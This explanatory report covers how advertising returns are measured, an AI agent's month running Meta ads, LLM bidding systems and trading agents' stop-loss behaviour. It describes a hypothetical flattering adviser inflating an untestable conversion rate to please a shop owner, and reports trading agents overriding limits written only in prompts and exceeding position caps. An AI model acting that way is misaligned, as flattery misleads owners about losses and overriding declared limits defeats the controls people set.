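The last figure is easy to reproduce. eBay's American revenue was about $2,881 million a year, so the advertisements brought in roughly $19 million, but they cost about $51 million. Each dollar spent returned about 37 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from −124% to −3%, which includes the −100% return expected if the advertisements did nothing but excludes breaking even in the short term.

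The conventional methods failed because people who are about to buy also search and click more, so spending on search advertisements rises with sales even if the advertisements cause none of them. A language model given the same spreadsheet would find the same correlation, and even an honest one could recommend a larger budget.

eBay's result may not apply to a small shop. The advertisements did bring in new users and raised purchases among people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They failed on average because most of the money went on frequent customers, who already knew about eBay. A shop that few people have heard of has fewer such customers to pay for. The owner could ask how many of the 90 buyers had bought before or had searched for the shop by name.

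### How large a trial has to be

An adviser might reasonably suggest that the owner run an experiment too. Lewis and Rao (2013) explain why that may not settle the question in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. They analysed 25 randomised trials in which large American retailers and financial companies spent $2.8 million on advertising.

In a typical retail trial, the advertising cost $0.14 per person. Customers spent $7 on average during the campaign, but most bought nothing and a few bought a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. With a 50% profit margin, the campaign needed to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to earn a 25% return.

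With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

$75 × √(2 / 1,000,000) ≈ $0.11

A true effect of $0.35 is about 3.3 times the standard error, so the trial would probably detect it. With 100,000 people in each group, the effect would be about the same size as the standard error, and the trial would miss it about three times in four.

Finding out whether the campaign made money is much harder, because a 25% return differs from breaking even by only $0.07 a person. The trial would need about 41 million people for that difference to equal three standard errors. In the 25 real trials, the median confidence interval for ROI was about 100 percentage points wide, and only three trials could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

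Lewis and Rao warn that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms or new products. A trial could be easier for the shop in some ways, but it would have the same basic problem. Suppose the shop would normally make 100 sales in each half of the country, and the owner spends the $4,000 in only one half. If the advertising brings 60 extra sales, that half makes 160 sales and the other makes 100. Chance makes the difference uncertain by about 32 sales either way, so the owner would know that the advertising works, but not whether it brings the 80 extra sales needed to break even. A new shop that would sell almost nothing without advertising wouldn't need the comparison, because almost every sale would come from the advertising.

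A small randomized trial is usually a better guide to an advertisement's effect than a non-random comparison of people who saw it with people who didn't. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the platform shows it to people who would have made one more purchase per 1,000 than the others anyway, the advertisement will appear to have six times its break-even effect even if it persuades nobody.

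### Newer tests of attribution

Attribution has become more sophisticated since then, but it can still be badly wrong. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who work at TikTok, examined the advertising that the company buys to attract new users. They compared TikTok's attribution figures with 18 rounds of randomised tests in up to eight markets. In the eight results they give in detail, attribution overstated the number of incremental users, those who came because of the advertising, by 179% to 334%, so only about 23–36% of the users credited to advertising were incremental.

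TikTok is as familiar as eBay, so many of its new users would have joined without seeing an ad. The researchers withheld the overall figures as commercially sensitive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can also understate the effect of advertising, when ads encourage people to arrive by unpaid routes.

Their remedy is to correct the daily figures with occasional experiments. When they checked the corrected figures against later experiments, the error was about 91% smaller than with raw attribution. TikTok then used the corrected figures to move its budgets, and the share of credited users who would have come without the ads fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that fall the system caused.

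*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes randomised trials as the recognised way to measure advertising's effect, and *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) notes that they also capture sales made in places the advertiser's attribution doesn't cover. But trials are costly, so advertisers won't run one for every campaign. The second paper proposes routinely withholding ads from a random part of every audience, so that evidence builds up during normal business. That suits a company with hundreds of campaigns much better than a shop with one.

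### An agent with $1,500

Giorgio Liapakis's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* is the most detailed public account of a language model running a small campaign. In January 2026 Liapakis, who runs an AI consultancy, gave an agent $1,500 and control of a Meta advertising account. He asked it to find subscribers for his newsletter about AI and marketing, ideally for less than $2.50 per lead. The agent ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could make images, publish and pause advertisements, change budgets and build sign-up pages.

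Each morning Liapakis typed one command. The agent started with no memory of earlier days, so it read its own logs. It then fetched the latest figures, made its decisions and wrote down its reasons. Over 31 days, it produced more than 5,500 lines of notes.

In the first week the agent tried more than ten formats, including magazine covers and cardboard signs. Meta's system showed most of them to almost nobody, so the agent learned little about whether they would have worked. Sketches on whiteboards and in notebooks did best. The agent paused two formats when they reached $8 a lead, a ceiling Liapakis had set in advance.

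By day 12, one whiteboard advertisement was bringing in leads at $1.29 each. After three days below the target, the agent raised the daily budget by 20%, from $50 to $60, as its rules allowed. It recorded its confidence as "Medium-High", noted that the sample was small, and planned to return to $50 if the seven-day cost rose above $3 a lead. This is a sensible way to record a decision, but the best of many advertisements will usually look better than it really is.

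The agent could check from the first day who was signing up, but did not do so until day 16. It then found that some of the leads were cleaning companies and recruitment agencies, which were never likely to become customers. Liapakis writes in one place that the agent "didn't bother" to look earlier and in another that he "forced the issue", so it is unclear who noticed the problem. The agent wrote five new advertisements in language meant for marketers, but Meta's system didn't show four of them.

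Meta credited some leads to the wrong day or advertisement, which made a drop in cost to $2.26 a lead on day 20 look like a breakthrough. The agent then made a rule to use seven-day averages and never rely on a single day's figures.

After 21 days, Liapakis changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses. The cost per lead rose above $50. He reversed the change a few days later, but the campaign never fully recovered. It ended with 243 leads for $1,493, or $6.14 each.

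Liapakis says the experiment's biggest drop in performance came with the email change, but that change can't explain why the campaign missed its target. If the agent spent the money evenly, it had spent about $1,010 by day 21. At the target of $2.50 a lead, that should have brought about 400 leads, but the whole month brought only 243. So the cost per lead was probably well above the target before he changed the form.

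The higher cost per lead also doesn't prove that the change was a mistake. A $50 lead is a better purchase than a $6 one if the person is more than about eight times as likely to become a paying customer, but nobody measured that likelihood.

Liapakis accepts that the campaign failed by its own definition. But he argues that if a new employee or agency had produced these results for a new account in a niche market, one would say "promising, needs more runway", though he adds "(or maybe that's just cope)". This time the owner, not the AI, gave the optimistic verdict. The agent's final cost per lead was nearly two and a half times the target but below the $8 ceiling, so the ceiling would not have stopped the campaign as a whole.

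This was one small trial with no comparison group, so nobody knows what a human marketer or Meta's own automated tools would have achieved with the same $1,500. The agent's mistakes are more informative than its final score because they show where a campaign's figures can mislead an agent even when it keeps good records.

### What two sales can tell an adviser

The campaign's cost per lead is fairly precise. If leads arrive at random at a steady rate, a count of 243 is compatible with a true average of about 213 to 276, or a cost of roughly $5.40 to $7.00 per lead. An adviser can't plausibly claim that the campaign met its $2.50 target.

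But leads bring in no money until they buy something, and the newsletter had nothing to sell. Suppose it had offered a product and 1% of the leads had bought it, for about two sales. With two observed sales, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of sales from such a campaign runs from about 0.2 to 7. The cost of winning a customer could therefore be around $200 or more than $6,000.

The table shows how little two sales would reveal about the true share of leads who buy.

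| True share of leads who buy | Expected sales from 243 leads | Chance of exactly two sales | Long-run cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 22% | $1,229 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 26% | $614 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 9% | $307 |
| 3% | 7.3 | 2% | $205 |

If a customer is worth $400, the campaign makes money at a 2% conversion rate and loses money at 1%. Getting exactly two sales is about 2.8 times as likely at 1% as at 2%. An owner who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still see about a one-in-four chance that the profitable rate is the true one.

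An optimistic adviser can err much more about the share of leads who will buy than about the cost per lead. It can report every dashboard figure correctly, assume that 2% of leads will buy "once the follow-up emails improve", and recommend spending another $1,500. The data can't refute that assumption. If the adviser also tends to please the owner, this is the easiest number to adjust, because the change won't contradict anything the owner can see.

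More data would help, but it is expensive. Measuring the share of leads who buy to within about 20% of its true value takes nearly 100 sales. If 1% of leads buy and each lead costs $6.14, that many sales would require about $59,000 of advertising. A small business will usually have to decide whether to continue long before it has spent that much, so the adviser should state the rate it is assuming and where it comes from, and also calculate the result at half that rate.

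The quality of the leads is also uncertain. If a third of the 243 were people who would never buy, each useful lead cost about $9.20, above the $8 ceiling. The agent applied the ceiling as instructed, but it counted the cleaning companies as leads.

### Systems that set budgets and bids

Researchers at large platforms have built more specialised systems, which give a language model a narrow role and add training or controls to make up for its weakness with numbers.

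*DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between periods of the day, with the aim that the last dollar earns the same return in every period. If another dollar would earn more in the morning than in the evening, the system should move money to the morning until the difference disappears. One language model proposes a division from a few past examples, and another refines it as results come in. The researchers trained both with a reward that falls when returns are uneven or the allocations don't add up to the budget.

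In simulations built from real advertising data, a single general-purpose model that made the whole plan did worst. Splitting the work between two models helped considerably, and the extra training helped further. When the day was divided into two to ten periods, the full system beat the strongest competing method by 10.6% to 12.2%. Song and colleagues don't report a test on live campaigns.

DARA also takes the total budget as given, so it can't recommend spending less. It might spread the shop's budget so that an additional sale costs $67 at any time of day. That plan would be well balanced, but the shop would lose $17 on each additional sale.

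Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HOBA*, describe a system that bids for advertising space on a large platform, and they tested it on live campaigns. The authors work at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. HOBA works at three speeds:

- Every hour a language model (GPT-4o) reviews the campaign and sets limits, such as the highest and lowest bids and how quickly to spend.
- Every two minutes a learning algorithm chooses one of several bidding programs that the company has already trained.
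- In each auction the chosen program makes a bid. The system forces the bid to stay within the hourly limits and usually within 20% of the previous one.

If the language model gives an invalid answer, the system asks again up to three times. If it still gets no valid answer, it returns to the last valid settings. An invalid answer therefore can't lead directly to an extreme bid.

On a standard benchmark, HOBA beat the best competing method by 3.0% to 12.1%. In this test, removing the language model lowered HOBA's score by 7.1%, and neither of two substitutes recovered most of that loss. The score was still 6.8% lower with fixed rules in the language model's place, and 4.8% lower with a simple neural network.

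In December 2025, Wu and colleagues compared HOBA with the platform's existing system in a randomised test involving 4,982 campaigns over seven days.

| Measure | Existing system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns within their target cost, weighted by spending | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Value of conversions | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
| Conversion value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |

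These are good results, but the $1.5 million increase in value came partly from spending more. The figures imply that spending rose by about 4.7%, which accounts for nearly 60% of the increase, and better returns account for the rest. Wu and colleagues count the fuller use of budgets as a gain because it "eliminates underspend waste". Unspent budget is lost revenue for the platform, but the advertiser keeps that money and gains from spending it only if it brings in enough additional profit.

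The test also measured conversions the platform could track, not incremental sales. HOBA did worse than the existing system on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, where it falls back on a more cautious bidding program. A small business may well be in that group. Liapakis's campaign brought in about eight leads a day, but if 1% of them bought, that would be about one sale every two weeks.

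### Advice from the company that sells the advertising

Advertising platforms now offer their own AI advisers, so owners no longer need to build an agent or paste figures into a chat window. Google describes Ask Advisor, which is still in beta, as a conversational assistant inside Google Ads that explains a campaign's performance, finds areas to improve and suggests new text and images. It follows an earlier tool, Ads Advisor, which could apply changes to an account after the user approved them. *Evolve your marketing with new AI tools* (Moser, 2026) announced further agentic features for Ask Advisor in August.

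Meta has opened its AI business assistant to all advertisers. According to MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies*, the assistant can update an account's spending limits, and Meta found a 12% lower cost per result among businesses that applied its recommendations. Such recommendations can include "increasing a budget" or showing ads to a broader audience (Meta, *Ad recommendations*, 2026).

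Google and Meta earn more when advertisers spend more, at least in the short run. Blake and colleagues observed that advertising firms, publishers and analytics consultants all benefit from larger budgets, and that biased measurement can justify those budgets. They cite Google's website, where in 2013 the company advised advertisers to calculate ROI by subtracting the cost of its ads from the revenue from sales made through them. That method treats every sale attributed to an ad as caused by the ad, the same error that made eBay's returns look so high.

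A platform that earns more when advertisers spend more may still give unbiased advice, because it also wants them to stay for years, and those who lose money tend to leave. A larger budget is sometimes the right recommendation, for example when a profitable campaign runs out of money every afternoon. The platform may also have better evidence than an independent adviser. Meta's *unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the marketing api* (2025) says that its estimates of improvement come from the company's own experiments. But these estimates are averages across advertisers, and Meta warns that a high opportunity score does not guarantee good performance.

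Meta's 12% figure is harder to interpret. Businesses that follow recommendations may differ from those that don't, and a lower cost per result doesn't show whether the results would have happened without the ads. Even if the improvement is real, a 12% reduction would take the shop's cost per sale from $67 to about $59, which is still more than the $50 it earns.

Suggestions for new text may also bring less than an owner hopes. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. Generative AI had no detectable effect on sales when the retailer used it for marketing messages and the titles of Google advertisements, but a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by as much as 16.3%. The chatbot gave those customers live help they had not had before, whereas the advertising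 tools had to improve on existing practice. The models are now old, but an owner would need better evidence than these trials to expect an assistant's rewritten advertisements to raise sales from 60 to 100.

To test fairly for bias, researchers could give the platform's adviser and an independent assistant the same figures from campaigns that randomised trials have shown to be losing money, then compare how often each recommends cutting the budget. No one appears to have published such a comparison, so it is still unknown whether platforms' advisers favour spending more than the evidence warrants.

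Owners can also connect an outside assistant to their account. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) describes a connector that lets other companies' AI agents manage Meta advertisements. An outside assistant doesn't share Meta's financial interest in a larger budget, but if it relies on Meta's attribution, it will make the same mistakes about which sales the advertisements caused.

The owner can reduce the conflict of interest by asking the platform's adviser only how to divide a fixed budget between the shop's advertisements, since the platform's data are most useful for that question. The size of the budget depends on the shop's profit margin, how many buyers would have come anyway and what else the owner could do with the money. The platform's adviser may have none of this information unless the owner supplies it.

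## Stop-loss calls in trading

Researchers can compare a forecast about a share with what happened next because they can look up its price at any time, whereas the owner of an advertising campaign may never learn how many sales it caused. Trading also has a long-established stop rule, the stop-loss order, so researchers can compare an agent's judgement with a fixed limit.

### What a stop-loss order does

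Suppose the shop owner buys 50 shares at $100 each and places a stop-loss order at $90. If the price falls to $90, the broker sells the shares at the best price then available. In a calm market that will be close to $90, and the owner loses about $500.

A stop-loss order guarantees an attempt to sell but not the price. If the company announces bad results overnight, the shares might close at $93 and open at $78. The broker would sell at about $78, and the owner would lose $1,100. The owner could add a minimum price of $88, but then the shares would remain unsold at $78 and the order would give no protection.

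A stop rule can also lose money on a share that ends up where it started. Many rules set a price at which to buy back. If the owner buys at $100 and sells at $90 three times, the $5,000 shrinks to $3,645, even if the share then returns to $100. A wider stop triggers less often but loses more each time.

*Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, from ACFR, a finance research centre in Auckland, describes a common variant called the trailing stop. The selling price starts a fixed percentage below the purchase price and moves up when the share rises. With a 10% trailing stop, a share that climbs from $100 to $130 has a selling price of $117, so the order protects part of the gain. Advisor Perspectives (2025), an investment-industry site, cites a 2009 study by Lei and Li that found trailing stops better than fixed ones at reducing risk.

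### When a stop rule raises returns

Whether a stop rule makes money depends on what prices tend to do after a fall. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When do stop-loss rules stop losses?*, worked this out for rules that move a portfolio out of an investment once its losses reach a set level. In the simplest case, where the owner sells everything and holds cash, the effect is:

change in average return = share of time in cash × (return on cash − investment's expected return during that time)

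If prices follow a random walk, past falls say nothing about future returns, and the investment's expected return is the same after a fall as at any other time. Say it earns 0.8% a month on average, cash earns 0.3%, and the rule keeps the owner in cash a fifth of the time. The rule then costs 0.1 percentage points a month:

0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.1

If an investment's price follows a random walk and it is expected to earn more than cash, a stop-loss rule like this always lowers the expected return. But if losses tend to continue, the rule can raise it. For example, if the investment's expected return after a fall is −0.2% a month, the rule adds 0.1 percentage points a month.

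Kaminski and Lo also tested stop rules on stock-index futures. Some rules based on losses over longer intervals raised the average return and substantially reduced its volatility. So a random walk doesn't fully describe prices, but the result doesn't support putting a tight stop on every share.

A stop rule is more attractive for an advertising campaign than for a share, because a campaign's past losses are a much better guide to its future ones. When bad news about a company comes out, its share price drops at once, and the next buyer pays less. An advertiser gets no such discount after poor results. A campaign that costs $67 a sale this week will probably cost about the same next week unless something changes.

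People also use stops to limit risk, even if it means lower returns. In a thesis on American shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules earned less on average than an optimised benchmark but reduced overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets.

A stop-loss order can also protect against a forecast that is wrong in a way nobody has noticed, because the order itself needs no forecast. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, discusses a leveraged share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007. Under a normal distribution based on the previous year's figures, the chance of such a loss was about one in 800 billion. The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong.

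### Selling winners and keeping losers

Many investors, left to themselves, do roughly the opposite of what a stop-loss order does. They tend to sell winning investments too soon and hold losing ones too long, a pattern that Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the "disposition effect" in 1985.

The best-known study, *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?* (Odean, 1998), analysed trading records from 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. The investors sold winners at a much higher rate than losers, except in December, when many sold losers to reduce their tax. Neither a wish to rebalance their portfolios nor trading costs explained the pattern, and the investments' later performance didn't justify it.

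Not all investors are reluctant to take losses. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007) found that 84% of investors in Taiwan sold winners faster than losers, but mutual funds and foreign investors there were not reluctant to take losses. Those two groups made less than 5% of trades by value.

The disposition effect resembles escalation of commitment, but an investor can show it without putting in more money, just by not selling. That makes it easy to miss in advice. An assistant that replies "there's no need to rush" to someone holding a falling share has in effect recommended keeping the whole position.

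### Forecasts with nobody to please

Sycophancy can't explain a forecast that is too hopeful when no user has expressed any hope. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested GPT-4o under that condition. They chose 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023 and ten shares of different sizes for each month. For every share, they gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns, without naming the company, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They also asked for a low and a high figure, each with a one-in-ten chance that the actual return would fall beyond it. They sent each request without any conversation history.

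GPT-4o's forecasts of monthly returns averaged 2.0%. The shares had averaged 1.38% a month over the years in the prompt, and they went on to earn 1.12%. Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between forecasts and outcomes could be due to chance in this sample of 485 usable answers (p = 0.11). But the forecasts were higher than the shares' past returns by a statistically significant margin, and Chen and colleagues report that forecasts clearly exceeded outcomes in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. When they instead asked the model for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answer was 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

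GPT-4o overestimated returns most for shares with poor records, the ones people are most likely to ask about selling. Some optimism about these shares is reasonable, since a share that did badly over one decade will often do better in the next. But GPT-4o's forecasts were also too high on average for shares with good records.

Three of the 485 forecasts (0.62%) were below zero, so an investor who told the model to sell whenever it predicted a loss would almost never sell. An unbiased forecaster would also predict few losses, because shares rise on average. The bias is easier to see with an investor who needs a minimum return to justify the risk. If that minimum is 1.5% a month, the investor would sell on an accurate forecast of 1.12% but hold on GPT-4o's forecast of 2.0%. An exit rule that depends on forecasts with this bias will seldom trigger a sale.

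The model's ranges were also too narrow. The actual return fell between the low and high figures 69.3% of the time, below the intended 80%. In an earlier study, American finance chiefs' ranges for the whole market contained the actual return 36% of the time. Most of the model's misses were returns above the high figure. Returns fell below the low figure in 11.4% of cases, close to the intended 10%. So someone setting a stop may learn more by asking an assistant how far the share could fall in a bad month than by asking what return it expects.

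GPT-4o also relied too heavily on recent results. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave it the previous 12 weeks of returns for 1,283 groups of ten shares and asked it to rank the shares in each group by their likely return over the next week. The model gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, whereas people who had ranked the same shares gave it about three times as much. Shares that had just risen actually tended to do slightly worse the next week, so the model's rankings were less accurate than random ones would have been.

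Instructions helped only a little. The researchers had the model predict the direction of the American market and tried several prompts to discourage extrapolation. The best one explained that investors wrongly expect recent trends to continue and asked the model to consider a reversal. It reduced the weight the model placed on the latest month by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21. None of the prompts against optimism brought the model's expected returns into line with the shares' history. GPT-4o could describe these biases well when asked but still showed them.

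The format of the figures mattered more. GPT-4o's forecasts were below the historical average when it was given a line chart of prices and above it when it was given a bar chart of returns. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, twice the average gap between its forecasts and the actual returns in the main test. An investor who pastes in a screenshot of a price chart from a brokerage app may therefore get a more pessimistic answer than one who pastes in the returns, even if neither has told the model what they hope to hear.

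Extrapolation probably extends beyond shares. The model ranked the same numbers similarly when the researchers described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flow. If weekly sales figures have a similar effect, an assistant could too readily recommend raising a shop's advertising budget after one good week or cutting it after one bad week.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o, but Chen and colleagues don't report the optimism test for them. All three models are now old. Several 2026 studies test newer models on trading, but they score the models' decisions or profits and don't check whether the models' expected returns are too high. The test needs only price histories from after a model's training, so somebody should repeat it on current models.

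### When the agent chooses the exit

Researchers can't tell from a model's biased forecasts when it will sell. In tests of corporate investment decisions, for instance, one model was quick to take money from a losing division. To find a disposition effect, researchers need to observe agents that hold an asset and can choose when to sell it.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created a market in which language-model agents traded shares. Each agent started with cash and four shares and could trade in each of 20 rounds. Each round, a share paid a random dividend averaging 0.7 units, and cash earned 5%. At the end, the researchers bought back every share for 14 units. Under these rules a share was always worth 14, and the researchers told the agents so in the prompt.

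The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents were 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. This looks like a small disposition effect.

The effect may also be partly an artefact of how gains are measured. Ouyang and Sui count an agent's original shares as bought at 14, which is also what they are worth. If the agent has bought no more shares, it has a "gain" whenever the price is above 14, which is also when selling is the right decision. An effect of 1.6 to 3.3 points remains after taking the agents' price forecasts into account, but this doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can expect a high price to last and still be right to sell an overpriced share. A better test would give agents different purchase prices at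 random and compare their decisions at the same market price.

Markets of Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o mini agents developed large bubbles, while prices in markets of DeepSeek V3 agents stayed almost exactly at 14. A newer version of Llama did nearly as well as DeepSeek V3, so results from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

A prompt can also make an agent stick with a losing approach. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 32 agents traded five American shares over 2024 and decided every ten days whether to change their trading style. Half of the agents were told to be averse to losses. With each of the four models tested, those agents were more inclined to keep their style after their results got worse. This shows that the models can act out a reluctance to accept losses when told to, but not that they have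 it without being told.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) present the largest record of agents outside the laboratory in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work at DX Research Group, which built the two platforms they describe and collects a fee on trades, so they have a commercial interest. But they also report that their agents lose money, which goes against that interest.

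On the first platform, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second, which opened in June, hosted more than 500 agents that users had set up, most of them given $10,000 of pretend money to trade at live prices. Nearly all the active agents ran on a Qwen model. They traded perpetuals, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and let traders borrow to take a larger position.

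Borrowing makes the decision to exit much more urgent. With five times leverage, the typical level here, $1,000 of the trader's money supports a $5,000 position. A 2% fall in the price costs the trader $100, and a fall of about 20% uses up the whole $1,000. The exchange then closes the position (liquidation), which is in effect a very expensive stop rule.

Of 6,400 positions that closed in June and July, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. The agents' typical leverage was the same in the most volatile markets as in the calmest, although prices moved nearly six times as much in the volatile ones.

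Users' choices contributed to the liquidations. About 62% of them came from agents that users had set up to follow trends and trade as often as possible, though these agents held only about 11% of positions. It's therefore hard to say how much of the risk came from the model and how much from the people who configured it.

The company asked the agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation, but stating it evidently didn't make them cautious enough. They did so in 45% of the turns when they opened a position, and those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The agents may simply have mentioned the danger more often when the trade was dangerous.

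The agents also failed to keep many gains. About 43% of positions had a chance to earn at least 3% within 24 hours of opening, and nearly half of those closed at a loss. This partly reflects hindsight rather than bad judgement, because any volatile price will pass through a high that nobody could have identified at the time. Typical positions also lasted only about two hours, so some of the gains may have come after the agent had sold.

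None of this is clear evidence of a disposition effect. In one four-day sample, positions that lasted more than a day made money and those that lasted less than an hour lost it, whereas traders who cling to losers should show the reverse. (Liquidations also cut some losing trades short, so this isn't proof that the agents were disciplined.)

In June 2026 the company also replayed 416 trading situations to three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in decision quality. It then showed the models situations three times each and required a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of them, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. None chose better than chance. The test covered what to trade rather than when to sell, but an investor who asks an assistant about a falling share should probably ask more than once to see whether the answer changes.

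Newer models can also make money while taking considerable risks. In *TrustTrade* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Grok-4 earned about 30% on average when they could invest everything, but each model's portfolio typically fell about 12% from its peak at some point. Whether that loss was too large depends on how much the investor was prepared to lose.

### When software carries out the exit

Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with a mechanical rule on the same positions. The rule sells if the price moves 2% against the trader or 4% in the trader's favour. Using the rule improved the result by an average of 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) per position, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 57 basis points. On a $5,000 position, the average improvement is worth $19.50.

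About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. Without those 205 positions, the rule still gained about 17 basis points. It would probably gain less with real money, because the platform filled simulated trades at exactly the current price, and real sellers often get worse prices in a falling market.

The rule didn't make the agents profitable, and neither did the other 15 exit rules the company tried. The best of the 16 still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, though its interval included a small profit. The agents were bad at predicting which way prices would move, and no exit rule can give them that ability.

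The company's own software sometimes failed to apply the protection. During one 48-hour period, a technical fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their exit orders.

A more favourable report comes from Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers four of its agents between February and August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, mainly in cryptocurrencies. Only 18.4% involved real orders, and the rest were simulated at live prices. For each trade, a language model chose the asset, the direction, the stop and the target within limits that people had set. A separate program then opened and closed the position.

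Of the total money lost on losing trades, 97.5% fell within the stops declared beforehand. If a position with a 1% stop loses 1.2%, for example, 1 point counts as inside the limit and 0.2 points as outside. Depending on the agent, 23% to 51% of losing trades went past their stops, but only by a median of 0.015 percentage points.

The result mostly reflects the program rather than the model, which didn't have to do anything when a trade reached its stop. All four agents also held winning trades longer than losing ones, the opposite of the disposition effect. This too mostly reflects the program, since one would expect it when a program closes losing trades at a fixed stop and leaves winning ones open. Cryptocurrencies also trade day and night, so the agents faced less risk of an overnight gap than someone who owns shares.

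Even so, one agent held more than its limit of five positions for 28 days. Stops were also switched off from 13 to 25 August, while the company was moving its systems. Naja and colleagues note that one agent's entire profit came from positions that closed outside its own rules, mostly during those days. An investor who saw only that agent's total profit might conclude that the stops were working well.

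Good stops didn't guarantee a profit here either. The busiest agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade and would still have lost 0.023% if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop. It won 42.5% of its trades but needed 44.6% to break even.

Published academic designs for AI trading agents often lack a stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the language model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), by two researchers at Texas A&M University, reviewed 15 designs. Seven had released their code, and none of the seven has either safeguard. None can place real orders either, so the omission is less alarming than it sounds, but it matters if someone connects the code to a brokerage account and assumes it already handles the risk.

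Three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, sold a whole position after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way caused a crash every time. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models prevented the crashes. Ordinary stop-loss orders might not, because many of them at similar prices would add to the selling.

### Forecasts, decisions and limits

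The studies observed different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. They describe a model that expects too much from shares, agents that let positions run to liquidation, and agents that keep 97.5% of their losses within limits.

| What the study observed | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast | Chen and colleagues | Average expected return of 2.0% a month, when shares earned 1.12% |
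| The model's own decision to sell | Ouyang and Sui | 1.6 to 5.0 points more likely to be a net seller with a gain |
| Mostly the agents' own exits | Barton and colleagues | 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, causing 74% of gross losses |
| A mechanical exit on the same positions | Barton and colleagues | 39 basis points better per position |
| A program applying declared stops | Naja and colleagues | 97.5% of gross losses within the stops |

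A single model could show all of these results. Suppose the shop owner's share has fallen from $100 to $89. The model might forecast a 2% rise next month, which suggests holding, but recommend selling when asked directly, because of the recent fall or a headline. Its recommendation could also change if the owner asked again. If the owner had placed a stop-loss order at $90, the broker would already have sold, and the model's advice would matter only if the owner were thinking of buying back.

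The studies also used different models, markets and periods, and nobody has yet tested one current model in all three situations with the same shares. So their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the situation and how much from the model. The comparison by Barton and colleagues comes closest, because it changes only the exit and keeps the same positions.

The agent must also be unable to override a declared limit. On the first of DX Research Group's platforms, users' settings for how often to trade took priority over their written instructions. On the second, when the written strategy called for it, agents traded far more often than the setting allowed. An agent could override a stop level that appears only in a prompt in the same way, and would then decide again whether to exit while the position is losing money.

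## What people do with an AI adviser's recommendation

The earlier calculations about a flattering adviser assumed that the owner would give each recommendation to continue exactly the weight it deserved. In experiments, people often trust advice too much or follow the wrong part of it, although one-sided advice has sometimes improved their decisions.

### Executives and a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Half then discussed the stock with peers, half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

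The result on accuracy is weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone was forecasting the price of the same share over the same month. Suppose the share stands at $100 and people first forecast $103. ChatGPT users then raise their forecasts to $106, and people who talk to peers lower theirs to $101. The peer group will be more accurate if the share ends the month at $98, but the ChatGPT users will be if it ends at $110. One share over one month can't show whether the peer group's caution was good judgement or luck.

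The rise in optimism doesn't depend on what the price did next, so it is the more reliable finding. But it may be partly specific to Nvidia. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the researchers chose that share because its price had risen so much, and a model that extends recent trends will be especially hopeful about such a share. (GPT-4o's own forecasts of share returns were too high in the tests described earlier.)

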